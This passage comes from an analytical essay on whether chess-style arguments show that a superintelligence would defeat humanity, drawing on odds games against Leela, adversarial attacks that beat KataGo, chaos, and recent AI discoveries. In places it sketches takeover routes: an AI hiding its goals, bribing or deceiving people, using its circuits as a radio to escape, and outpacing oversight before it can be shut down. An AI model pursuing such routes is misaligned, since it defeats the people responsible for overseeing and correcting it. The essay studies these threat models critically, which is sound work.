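The security expert Bruce Schneier has long complained about defences of the second kind. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005), he described how easily people imagine a detailed attack, such as terrorists spreading anthrax from crop dusters, and then defend against that attack alone. Airports banned small blades after the September 11 hijackers used them, and made passengers take off their shoes after Richard Reid hid a bomb in his.

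Schneier objects that this works only if you guess right. If a government spends billions protecting subways and the terrorists bomb a bus, the money is wasted. Protecting the subway may even send them to the bus. He would rather spend the money on finding terrorists and cutting off their funds, whatever they are planning, and on emergency services that can respond to any attack. In a post from *Entries Tagged "movie-plot threats"*, he later wrote about a real attack by men with guns and grenades, saying that none of the expensive measures against specific tactics and targets had helped.

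Listeners can also mistake an example of a takeover mechanism for a forecast. Someone who hears the disease story might call for better biosecurity, though the advocate told it to show that some method exists. That may still be progress if the listener used to think that an AI could never affect the physical world.

Schneier sees some use in specific scenarios. After a false report of a gunman caused panic at New York's Kennedy Airport, he called it a movie-plot threat that made no sense to defend against, but he added in the same post that police need training in such situations in general. They would learn to deal with a panicking crowd, which is useful whatever started the panic. A story about an engineered virus could be similarly useful if it made people ask who would notice an AI ordering biological materials, since the same people might notice it ordering something else.

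However, the comparison with terrorism assumes that the attacker has other options. A terrorist who can't get into the subway can clearly find a bus, but critics of the case for AI catastrophe doubt that a superintelligence would have a similar alternative. An advocate can't answer them by citing Schneier, and needs either a second mechanism that survives scrutiny or a good reason to think that greater intelligence would find one.

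## Does the stronger player still win from a worse starting position?

Yudkowsky bets on Stockfish in a game where both sides start with the same pieces. Critics reply that humanity would start with the armies, factories and power stations, while a rogue AI would at first have only some computers that belong to somebody else. They think the right comparison is chess at odds, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces.

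### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal, the physicist who investigated diamondoid bacteria, grew up playing at odds. His father was a tournament player, so the two of them had a good game only when his father took his own queen off the board. In 2023 titotal tried the same thing with Stockfish 14. He estimated his own rating at about 1100 and the program's at 3549. At that gap the Elo formula gives the weaker player about one point in 1.3 million games.

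In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal reports that he lost only one game in ten against Stockfish when he had an extra queen. He tried not to leave pieces unprotected, and he traded pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, he started with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, so his lead had grown from 30 per cent to 50 per cent. Stockfish also had fewer pieces left to trap him with.

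With two extra bishops he won about half the time, though he describes only four games. With an extra rook he lost about 20 games in a row before he managed a draw, and he needed about 30 more to get a win, a win rate of 2 per cent. A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but it starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. He was in effect playing the opening with level material, and Stockfish had usually erased most of his lead by the time the extra rook came into play. With an extra knight he lost every game.

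titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and had argued that there was no point in going into the details because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal replied that he was an amateur and could beat the chess engine Stockfish, which is much better than a grandmaster, as long as he had an extra queen. If Miles's reasoning held no matter what pieces each side had, it would also prove that Stockfish wins those games, which is false.

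That reply seems logically right. titotal didn't claim to know what the equivalent of a queen would be in a real conflict, and said we could learn very little about it from his experiment. One of his readers pointed out that designers of strategy games often give the computer a huge advantage in resources at the higher difficulty levels, and good human players beat it anyway. In those games the humans are the more skilled side, and the computer's extra resources aren't enough to make up for the difference in skill.

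The value of a handicap also depends on who is using it. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on chess engines. Kaufman thought an extra knight was worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (one title below grandmaster), perhaps 600 to his students, and about 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will probably lose a piece soon anyway. titotal's father could beat him without a queen, but Stockfish couldn't, because by the time titotal played Stockfish he knew how to use the extra queen.

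But Stockfish looks for the best move against the best reply, whoever it is playing. If every move loses to perfect play, its search does little to favor the one that an amateur is likely to answer badly. titotal suggested that a grandmaster might give odds better than an engine, because the grandmaster could pick traps that suited the opponent.

### Teaching an engine to expect mistakes

The developers of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) have since trained a specialized version to play from a worse starting position. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the method. The developers had Lc0 play without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human players, then trained the new version on those games.

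An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. The new Leela played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move, and won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. Leela scored 83 per cent, compared with Komodo's 33. The opponents were different, but it is hard to attribute such a large gap to that alone.

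Leela could still play worse when it searched more positions, an odd weakness that Joshi (2025) set out to fix in *Search-contempt*. In queen-odds games against a fixed opponent, it won 23 per cent when it searched 100 positions a move, 35 per cent at 800, and only 25 per cent at 20,000.

For example, suppose Leela can set a trap by offering a pawn. With invented numbers, Leela's expected score is 0.9 if the opponent takes the pawn and 0.1 if the opponent declines it, while a safe move is worth 0.2. The search tries both replies. Taking the pawn looks natural at first, so 7 of the first 10 tries go to that reply. Further search shows that taking it is a mistake, and nearly all later tries go to declining it. The trap's estimated value falls towards 0.1, so Leela plays the safe move and loses slowly.

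Joshi's method stops the search from improving the opponent's replies. After a set number of tries, it freezes the proportions and picks all later replies at random in those same proportions. In the example, 70 per cent of the tries go on taking the pawn, so the trap stays at

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

and Leela sets it. The search can still look as deeply as it likes for Leela's own best moves. With this change, the win rates at the three search levels became 37, 58 and 82 per cent, so extra thinking helped again. Joshi reports that Leela's odds bots, the versions that play the public on the website Lichess, gained about 150 rating points against humans.

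Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, had explained the reasoning behind this when discussing a single move. If two moves are equally good against perfect play, he wrote, the better one in practice is the one with the better expected result. A move that allows a brilliant checkmate can therefore be better than one that gives up a rook, because even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate, while giving up a rook is like resigning.

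### Jerusalem, and faster games

On 29 November 2025, 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela online at a classical time limit of 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. The organizers offered prize money for wins and draws. In 31 of the 38 games, Leela started without a rook. It won 18 of those, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*.

Leela's opponents at rook odds had an average rating of 2166. From the results, the Lc0 project calculated a performance rating of 2321 for Leela, meaning that it scored about as well without the rook as a player rated 2321 would be expected to score against the same opponents in normal games. Leela played up to 12 blitz games at once on one home computer. Many of its opponents were between 12 and 23 years old and probably better than their ratings, so 2321 probably understates Leela's performance.

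The Lc0 team also checked the humans' accuracy, a percentage that Lichess calculates by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's. Nobody beat Leela with less than 97 per cent. Some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent, and some drew with as much as 94. The team concluded that winning with an extra rook takes near-perfect play. But that conclusion rests on only five wins, and winners tend to have high accuracy anyway, because a mistake big enough to lower it much might also have thrown away the lead. The losing scores are more impressive, because they show that a player can start a rook up, play well for hours and still lose.

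The best players in the world have mostly played Leela at blitz, usually with three minutes each plus two seconds a move. Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster exceptionally strong at fast chess, played three matches in 2025. He drew the first, in which he had an extra queen and the games were even faster. In May he had an extra knight and planned to play three games. He won the first, lost the next two, and kept playing for a second win, which he did not get. Kaufman (2025) reported in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Nakamura's score of 12.5 per cent was still better than that of other top-50 players, who had scored 4 per cent in 80 games without winning any.

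Nakamura then tried playing with an extra rook, which made less difference than he expected. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, wrote that better hardware contributed only slightly to Leela's win.

In March 2026 Kaufman, who runs the bots on computers in his home, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game match in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. The first few hundred games were played at three minutes with no extra time, or something similar, and Leela scored over 86 per cent. Kaufman then allowed an extra second a move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 at blitz, won the prize. Xiong lost on his first day but finished with a total score of 20 to 14.

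| Leela's opponents | Handicap | Minutes + seconds a move | Human wins, draws, losses | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem players | Rook | 90 + 30 | 5, 8, 18 | 29% |
| Top-50 grandmasters | Rook | mostly 3 + 2 | 9, 11, 39 | 25% |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 + 2 | 2, 5, 7 | 32% |
| Nakamura | Knight | 3 + 2 | 1, 2, 13 | 12.5% |
| Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 + 1 | total score 20–14 | 59% |

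The grandmasters in the second row had an average rating of 2714, nearly 550 points higher than the players in Jerusalem, but did slightly worse. By Lc0's estimate, the difference between blitz and classical play at rook odds is about 600 rating points. More time to think therefore helps the human a great deal, perhaps as much as an extra piece would.

The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected in a forum thread that bullet and blitz games prove nothing because it is too easy to make silly errors in them. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, agreed that the bots would perform several hundred points worse in long games. He said it was hard to get titled players to play long games for a small prize, and easier for people to cheat in them. The objection is a good one against anyone who cites only the Nakamura matches, but it doesn't explain the result in Jerusalem.

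The organizers opened another challenge on 21 March 2026, with Leela starting without its two knights. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) predicted that winning would again take a player of about Xiong's strength. Leela was still improving. In December 2025 the queen-odds bot had moved to a larger network that gained about 50 rating points in tests against other bots, according to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*.

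These results weaken titotal's example without refuting his argument. By Lc0's estimate in late 2025, a human needed to be close to international master strength to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz, whereas titotal had beaten Stockfish easily with a rating of about 1100. Anyone who had used his 2023 results to decide how big a lead would be safe would have been badly wrong two years later, because somebody had built an opponent that was better at overcoming the same lead.

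### How Leela catches up

titotal's plan of trading everything is the right one, so Leela tries to prevent it. When it plays Black without a piece, Kaufman says, it has to choose cramped defences that avoid exchanges. In the queen-for-knight games, it often aimed for a closed position, with the pawns locked together, in which the human could find no way to make progress without giving back material. The humans who did beat it took more than 70 moves on average. Others gave back so much that they reached an endgame only a piece ahead, and then couldn't win it.

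Leela's 18 wins in Jerusalem came from complicated tactics that a master can usually see with enough time. Leela kept the board so chaotic that the players eventually missed something or ran short of time. One serious error would bring the game close to level, and a few small ones after that would lose it. The five humans who won found ways to simplify the position.

Kaufman thinks most losses come from a mixture of blunders and being gradually outplayed, though at full queen odds the human usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose. Another member of the forum argued that with good play the human wins at queen-for-knight odds, so Leela cannot win or even draw unless the human makes a mistake. That must be true, but Leela's method is to put people in positions where they make mistakes.

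### Who plays a million games against a bot?

Leela's odds bots had played over a million games on Lichess by December 2025, but the players chose when to play, which handicap to take and when to stop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games in which Leela gave up two or more pieces, argues that the statistics overstate the bot's strength.

People who start winning consistently tend to stop or switch to a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Leela moves fast, so its opponents speed up and play worse than they would against a person. A reader added that opponents probably resign too early, since the games don't affect their ratings and Leela will always accept a rematch. One user who had played more than a thousand games also distorted the graph, causing a spike at one of the largest handicaps. The analyst guessed that ratings estimated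 from this data might be a couple of hundred points too high.

Practice can help the weaker player win from a better starting position. A reader with a blitz rating of about 2470 lost his first couple of games against Leela at queen odds, worked out what to do, and played about 70 games until he had scored more than half the points. Xiong said that his many fast games against the queen-odds bot had helped him win the prize. The version of Leela they played did not learn from their games.

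The same discussion includes an example of a handicap too big for the stronger player to overcome. Someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in his life beat Leela on about his ninth attempt when it started without bishops or knights. Besides its king, Leela had only a queen, two rooks and pawns, so after a few trades he could consider each of its possible moves.

### Blind spots

So far the weaker side has needed extra pieces. Sometimes it can also manage without them, if the stronger side misunderstands something.

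Stockfish is bad at recognizing fortresses, which are positions where one side has far more material but no way to break through. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra rooks that can't accomplish anything, and Black can survive by moving the king back and forth. A beginner can see that this is a draw. Stockfish rates it as winning for White until its search reaches the rule that ends a game after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, and Leela does no better.

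This rarely matters in practice. Fortresses are uncommon, and one commenter explained that Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it holds up in a large number of test games. Code for detecting fortresses hasn't usually added enough strength to be worth the complication. A fortress also saves only half a point, and to exploit the flaw you would have to reach a fortress against an opponent that is better than you at everything else.

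In March 2016 the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol won the fourth game of his match against AlphaGo, DeepMind's program. After the second game, Yudkowsky (2016) had written in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that Lee was probably far outclassed, and that for all anyone knew AlphaGo might win even if it gave him a one-stone handicap. He also mocked the professionals who thought they could see AlphaGo's mistakes.

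Yudkowsky added a note saying that this loss had at least partly invalidated what he had written. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that some of the moves that had looked stupid really were stupid. He suggested the name "Kasparov Window" for the period in which a machine is better than people in some ways but still has flaws that a person can learn to exploit. He thought the window might be wider than he had expected, though he believed chess programs had left it years earlier.

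In Go it was much wider. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. To evaluate a move, the attacker used KataGo's own network to predict the reply.

The first attacker won against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers blocked that trick and trained another attacker, which led KataGo to build a big ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chances was above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

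The attacker won 97 per cent of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, which already made KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched 10 million, the attacker won 36 games out of 50. Yet the attacker played badly enough to lose to human amateurs. Elo ratings cannot describe these results, because any ratings that favour the attacker over KataGo and KataGo over the amateurs must also favour the attacker over the amateurs.

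Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Although the bot had greater general skill, he even won after giving it nine handicap stones, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically anybody.

To fix this flaw, KataGo's developer started including ring positions in its training in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it started winning again, taking 47 per cent of games with a slightly different ring.

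Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences:

- **More training on known attacks.** A new attacker still beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move.
- **An arms race.** The researchers trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final attacker won 42 per cent of games against the final defender at the same level of search.
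- **A different kind of neural network.** They trained a new Go program on a design borrowed from image recognition, and it lost 78 per cent of games to a ring attack.

Each defender learned to beat the attacks it had already met, but it didn't learn the general idea, which a person can explain to a novice. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer doubted that the particular variation meant much. The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the arms-race defender 81 per cent of the time when the defender did a modest amount of search, but only 4 per cent when it searched eight times as much.

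These results are encouraging for the weaker side, but the attackers could play as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and losing had no consequences. Pelrine then used what they had found. Without a copy to practise on, they might have taken much longer to discover the ring. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

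The attacks also resemble how Leela plays against people. In both cases, one side can predict the other's mistakes and chooses moves that would be poor against a perfect opponent. So whether flaws like these help humanity depends on whether people can predict an AI's mistakes better than it can predict theirs.

### What you need to know about the position

The Lc0 project estimates that at classical time limits, Leela without a rook would be an even match for a player rated about 2400, and without a knight for one rated about 2600. If the Elo formula holds for odds games, which is doubtful, a player rated 2400 would score about 0.24 points a game against Leela without a knight, and Carlsen, rated 2804, would score about 0.76. All of these players are far weaker than Leela at ordinary chess, so someone who knew only that would expect Leela to beat Carlsen without a knight, but by these estimates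 Carlsen would be the favorite.

The forecaster still doesn't need to predict any moves, but he does need to know which pieces are missing, how long the players have to think, and that Leela trained for odds while Stockfish didn't. For Pelrine's games he would also need to know about the ring. He needs these facts to judge whether the stronger side is starting from a lost position, and the odds results show that this can be hard to tell from the outside. Nakamura, one of the best living judges of a chess position, was surprised to lose with an extra rook.

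We can't use the chess argument to predict whether humanity or a superintelligence would win without specifying the starting position. An AI that its developers catch while it is still confined to their computers is in a much worse position than the one in *AI 2027*, which already runs the factories when it attacks. Even if the two AIs were equally intelligent, it might be sensible to bet on different winners.

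## Is the real world enough like chess?

When Leela plays without a rook, the game is otherwise ordinary chess. Both players know the rules and see the whole board, nobody else takes part, each side wants to checkmate the other, and moves use no resources and always work. A conflict between people and a superintelligence would differ on all these points, and the differences don't all help the same side.

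In a real conflict, unlike in chess, nobody knows all the rules. Stockfish can't surprise you with a new way of moving a bishop, but whoever first discovers a flaw in software or a fact about the brain can use it. That should favour the side that learns faster, presumably the AI, although such discoveries often take experiments and people would initially control the laboratories.

It is harder to say whether hidden information would help a hostile AI or the people opposing it. The AI could keep its goals secret, so that people didn't know a game had started. But its developers can read what it writes and put copies of it in invented situations as often as they like, and it may not be able to tell whether a situation is real. Hidden information also makes luck matter more, which helps the weaker player. In poker, for example, a beginner can win a hand against a professional.

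Unlike chess pieces, people can change sides. An AI could pay them, trick them, or play one government off against another, as the AIs do in *AI 2027*. People might also have other AIs on their side, as Buterin hopes. Extra players therefore help whichever side is better at making allies, which isn't always the smarter side, because people may not trust it.

People would start with nearly all the resources, which favours them, but the handicap games show that a lead can be worth much less than the side holding it thinks. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* suggests that a powerful enough AI might "eat the stock market" in a month starting from $1,000, or beat the world's combined armed forces with a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start. It supports this by analogy with a superhuman Go player who gives the human champion two stones and still wins, and offers no calculation for the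 $1,000 or the 72 hours.

A chess player's only goal is to beat the opponent, but people and an AI might both prefer a deal to a fight, which would help whichever side was going to lose. People also want profits and new medicines, and they will give an AI resources to get them, whereas a chess player has no such reason to strengthen an opponent. And unlike a chess game, the contest doesn't end when people win, because somebody can build another AI.

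Moves in the physical world take time and money and sometimes fail. This favours people, because even an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than they do has to wait for concrete to set. But chess players have to take turns, whereas an AI working through computers could act many times before a committee could meet. A beginner who could move twice in a row whenever he liked could beat a grandmaster by attacking the king with one move and capturing it with the next.

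Counting the differences between chess and the real world isn't enough, because one might outweigh all the others. Several also depend on where the conflict takes place. Moves in software are fast and take few resources, as in chess, while moves in a factory or laboratory are slower and take more.

### Winning off the board

Yudkowsky argues that reality favours the smarter side more than chess does. His first point is that a real game of chess takes place in a wider world, which the players can also manipulate. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win such a game that a chess program never considers. A player could choose a move that is especially likely to fool this particular opponent, annoy him until he plays badly, switch the pieces while he isn't looking, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated.

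In the most extravagant method, a computer makes its own badly designed circuits act as a radio to get onto a nearby wireless network. It then builds a smarter AI on the internet, which invents molecular nanotechnology and rearranges the universe to look as if the computer had won the game. A player might also ignore the game and find another way to get whatever he wanted from winning.

The list is based on the idea that most things in the world affect many other things, so there are usually more routes to a result than anyone has thought of. Arbital notes a limit to this. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon, but an AI couldn't steer the Moon with pebbles, because it couldn't isolate an effect that it could control.

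The page's final claim is also more modest than its title. It is that a superintelligence has at least a one-in-three chance of having options we can't cover in advance. The claim excludes machines with extremely narrow options, such as one that only reports whether mathematical statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory.

The list shows that a real chess match offers more ways to win than the board game does, but the weaker player can use them too. A club player who can't beat Stockfish on the board can unplug it. Several of the other methods require hands, money or a friend in the room, and none of those requires talent for chess. So the extra options help the smarter side only if the ones it discovers are worth more than the ones its opponent already has. People who worry about superintelligence think they eventually would be, because the smarter side would keep finding more.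 This is much less clear early on, while someone else can still shut the AI down.

### The eleventh-century reader

At TED, Yudkowsky mentioned eleventh-century builders who receive the plans for an air conditioner. In Arbital's fuller version, someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if he saw a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation or demonstration, he wouldn't recognize it as a clever way to cool a house.

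He would not know that a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates, or that compressing the vapour makes it hot enough to release that heat outdoors. He might know that sweat cools the skin, but he would have no reason to think that a pump could move heat out of a cool room and into a hot street.

Arbital calls the air-conditioner case strong cognitive uncontainability, meaning that an agent can win by a method we wouldn't recognize as winning even if we saw it beforehand. This doesn't happen in chess played by the rules, since you could play out Stockfish's plan and see that it worked. If a superintelligence had methods like that, we might be more surprised than the chess analogy suggests.

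But the eleventh-century builders were no less intelligent than we are. They lacked several centuries of experiments on heat and gases, and without electric motors and refrigerant they couldn't have built an air conditioner even if they had understood it. The example shows that a good solution can be unrecognizable, but it gives little reason to think that one very clever builder could have invented the air conditioner by thinking hard.

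Known physics narrows the possibilities, but it may not tell us what a superintelligence's inventions would look like. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a superintelligence would have to get its energy from the Sun, the Earth or the Moon, as we do, and that its heat engines would obey the same limit on efficiency as ours. The essay concludes that the superintelligence's inventions may well look familiar. That may be right for power stations, which people understand thoroughly. But air conditioners obey the laws of physics too, and an eleventh-century reader who knew that energy is conserved would still have had no idea what one looked like, though he could have ruled out a machine that cooled the house without any source of power.

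### Twelve bounces

Chaos limits even an agent that knows all the relevant physics. In a chaotic system, small errors grow so quickly that long-range prediction becomes impossible. AI Impacts works out this limit for a simplified, frictionless pinball table with three round bumpers. Each bumper has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the bumpers for as long as possible.

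Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance e. Because the bumper is round, the ball meets a surface tilted slightly differently from the one you expected, by an angle of at least e/R. The bounce doubles this, just as tilting a mirror turns the reflection by twice the tilt. The real path and the expected one then spread apart on the way to the next bumper, where the error is at least

2 × (L/R) × e = 2 × (5/2) × e = 5e

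Every bounce therefore makes the error at least five times bigger. An error that starts at the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, grows to 0.04 mm after eight bounces, about 1 mm after ten, 5 mm after eleven and 2.4 cm after twelve. An error of 2.4 cm is more than the radius of a bumper, so a ball that you expected to hit the middle might miss altogether.

More intelligence doesn't help predict the ball's path, because the rules are already simple and known. Better equipment helps a little. Someone who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces, and aiming a million times more precisely would add only eight or nine. Beyond that, quantum mechanics limits prediction, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain.

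Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, extend the argument from pinball to systems that matter more to people, such as the weather and the brain. Beyond about ten days, detailed weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that place and time of year. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can also behave chaotically. If this makes some human behaviour unpredictable in principle, even a superintelligence would find it harder to control a person precisely for long. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody yet knows how far chaos in the brain affects what people do.

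Some people are extremely good at pinball, which is a problem for using it to show the limits of skill. AI Impacts explains that they keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by catching it on a flipper, then aiming it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers.

A superintelligence that couldn't predict how one engineer would react to a bribe could approach fifty engineers and adjust its offer after each reply. It could also prepare for events it can't predict, just as a builder can put a roof on a house without knowing whether it will rain in three weeks.

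This works only if there is a predictable route to the goal. Some pinball ramps release extra balls after a player has used them a few times, and AI Impacts guesses that designers do this to make the game chaotic again. People facing a smarter opponent might similarly try to make the contest more random. But this would protect them only if the opponent couldn't calculate the outcome either, and Leela does very well in positions that only look chaotic to a human.

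### Intelligence and power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should focus on an AI's power, meaning its ability to modify its environment, instead of its intelligence. People have gained enormous power since prehistoric times because their knowledge and tools improved, with hardly any change to their brains. Better knowledge and tools are also the difference between us and the eleventh-century builders.

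Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. They hope to stop capable systems from acquiring too much power by using methods that engineers already know. For example, a company can give each system access only to what it needs for its task and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold.

They consider chess a misleading guide because few real tasks resemble it. In chess, a human working with a program can hardly do better than play whatever it recommends. They attribute this mainly to speed, and say most work doesn't require long calculations at high speed. They therefore expect people who use AI to keep up with AI on its own in most fields.

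Whether the real world is enough like chess depends on which AI the people have. If the hostile AI is the best in the world, its opponents have to rely on a weaker AI or ask the hostile one for advice. The dispute between Buterin and Kokotajlo depended on the same question.

Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that people's power doesn't come mainly from intelligence. Physicists don't run the world, and Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, not because he can out-think everyone. Patel suspects that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning, whereas real power mostly comes from getting many people to cooperate.

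This is a strong objection to the story of a lone AI genius that schemes its way to power, but another of Patel's examples is less reassuring. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. A commenter replied to Patel that an AI could run as thousands of nearly identical copies, all working towards the same goals. If they did cooperate, the copies would resemble Britain more than Trevithick. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary capitalist way, which sounds like AI Impacts' gradual route to takeover.

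Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that can settle part of the argument. They expected AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance plays such a large part in both that people are already close to the limit. They complain that existing tests of persuasion require too little of people, such as agreeing with a claim or giving a £20 bonus to charity.

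Forecasting is easier to test. In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters competed as a team against the ten best AI systems on the website Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points a question, which could easily have been luck. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by about 20 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another test, where the scores are more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores on that test come from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is fair for ForecastBench but doesn't apply to Metaculus, where the professionals were still competing.

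The prediction about forecasting has held up so far. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, counts the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be, and uses the history of chess as a parallel. The forecasting results don't show that people are near a limit, since chess programs also had to match the best humans before they could pass them. We would need to see whether the AI systems stop improving at about the human level, and their gain between spring and summer was too small to tell.

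### AlphaZero's openings

If a smarter player wins by methods nobody has imagined, one might expect a superhuman chess program to overturn human ideas about chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero had a good chance to do so in 2017. It learned by playing against itself for less than a day, without using any human games, and then beat Stockfish.

The forum essay on forecasting superintelligence stresses how little AlphaZero overturned of what people knew about chess. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years. When DeepMind examined its neural network, it found that the network computed many of the quantities human players use, such as which side has more material. Experts could see the point of most of its moves. Its main lessons for them were to advance the pawn on the h-file a little more often and to be less afraid of giving up pawns to restrict the opponent. It also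 lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish.

The author expects much the same of a superintelligence asked to design a fusion power plant. It would start from known methods of confining plasma, run imperfect simulations, and choose experiments to improve its designs. It would do what human researchers do, but faster and more efficiently.

This is good evidence that greater intelligence doesn't always look like magic, but poor evidence that the weaker side would do well, because AlphaZero could beat any human while playing the openings humans recommended. The evidence also comes from a game that people had studied for centuries, in which every legal move is known. Readers of the essay replied that Go looks different. One suggested extrapolating from the progression of tic-tac-toe, chess and Go to still richer domains. Three board games are a weak basis for predicting a war, but it is reasonable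 to expect more surprises in fields that people have explored less.

### Cheap answers and expensive ones

In July 2026 an AI did overturn what many experts had expected, in a field that people had explored thoroughly. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant is a measure of how it stretches space. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, you can undo the map near any point. The conjecture says you can then undo it everywhere at once.

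Anthropic's model Claude Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The map's Jacobian determinant is always −2, but it sends three different points to the same place, so you can't tell from the result where you started. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). A brute-force search would need about 1,300 coefficients to vanish, but a typical polynomial of that degree has only 120 that can be adjusted, so Tao thought such a search was very unlikely to succeed. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

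Nobody could have predicted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but anyone who knew some algebra could check it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its computer-checked proof 20 July, the day of the announcement, and Tao published his explanation the next day. The counterexample is more like a brilliant chess move than like the air conditioner, because people recognized it as soon as they saw it.

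A week later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for signing digital documents. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with some guidance from a researcher who wasn't an expert in that kind of cryptography. For the smallest keys, the attack cut the expected work of breaking the scheme from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK yet.

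Experts already knew that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but not whether an attacker could find one in HAWK. One copy of Mythos rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another copy pursued it and made it work.

This kind of search is possible when attempts can be checked quickly. An AI can be wrong nearly all the time if it can recognize the one attempt that succeeds. Even in cryptography, checking isn't always quick. Mythos found an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct. Nobody could run that attack from start to finish to see that it worked, as the researchers could with the HAWK attack.

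These results weaken the argument from AlphaZero. Human theory lacked something important in both fields, and AI found it. The results also suggest that the chess comparison is most reliable for conflicts over software, where a move takes little effort and an attacker soon learns whether it has worked. They are much weaker evidence about physical technology.

Proteins are a better test of that. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented designs for small proteins meant to bind to five targets. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), specialized models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 bound their targets, or about 11 per cent. The AI could not predict which 35 would bind. When it redesigned parts of existing antibodies,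 about two-thirds of the designs worked.

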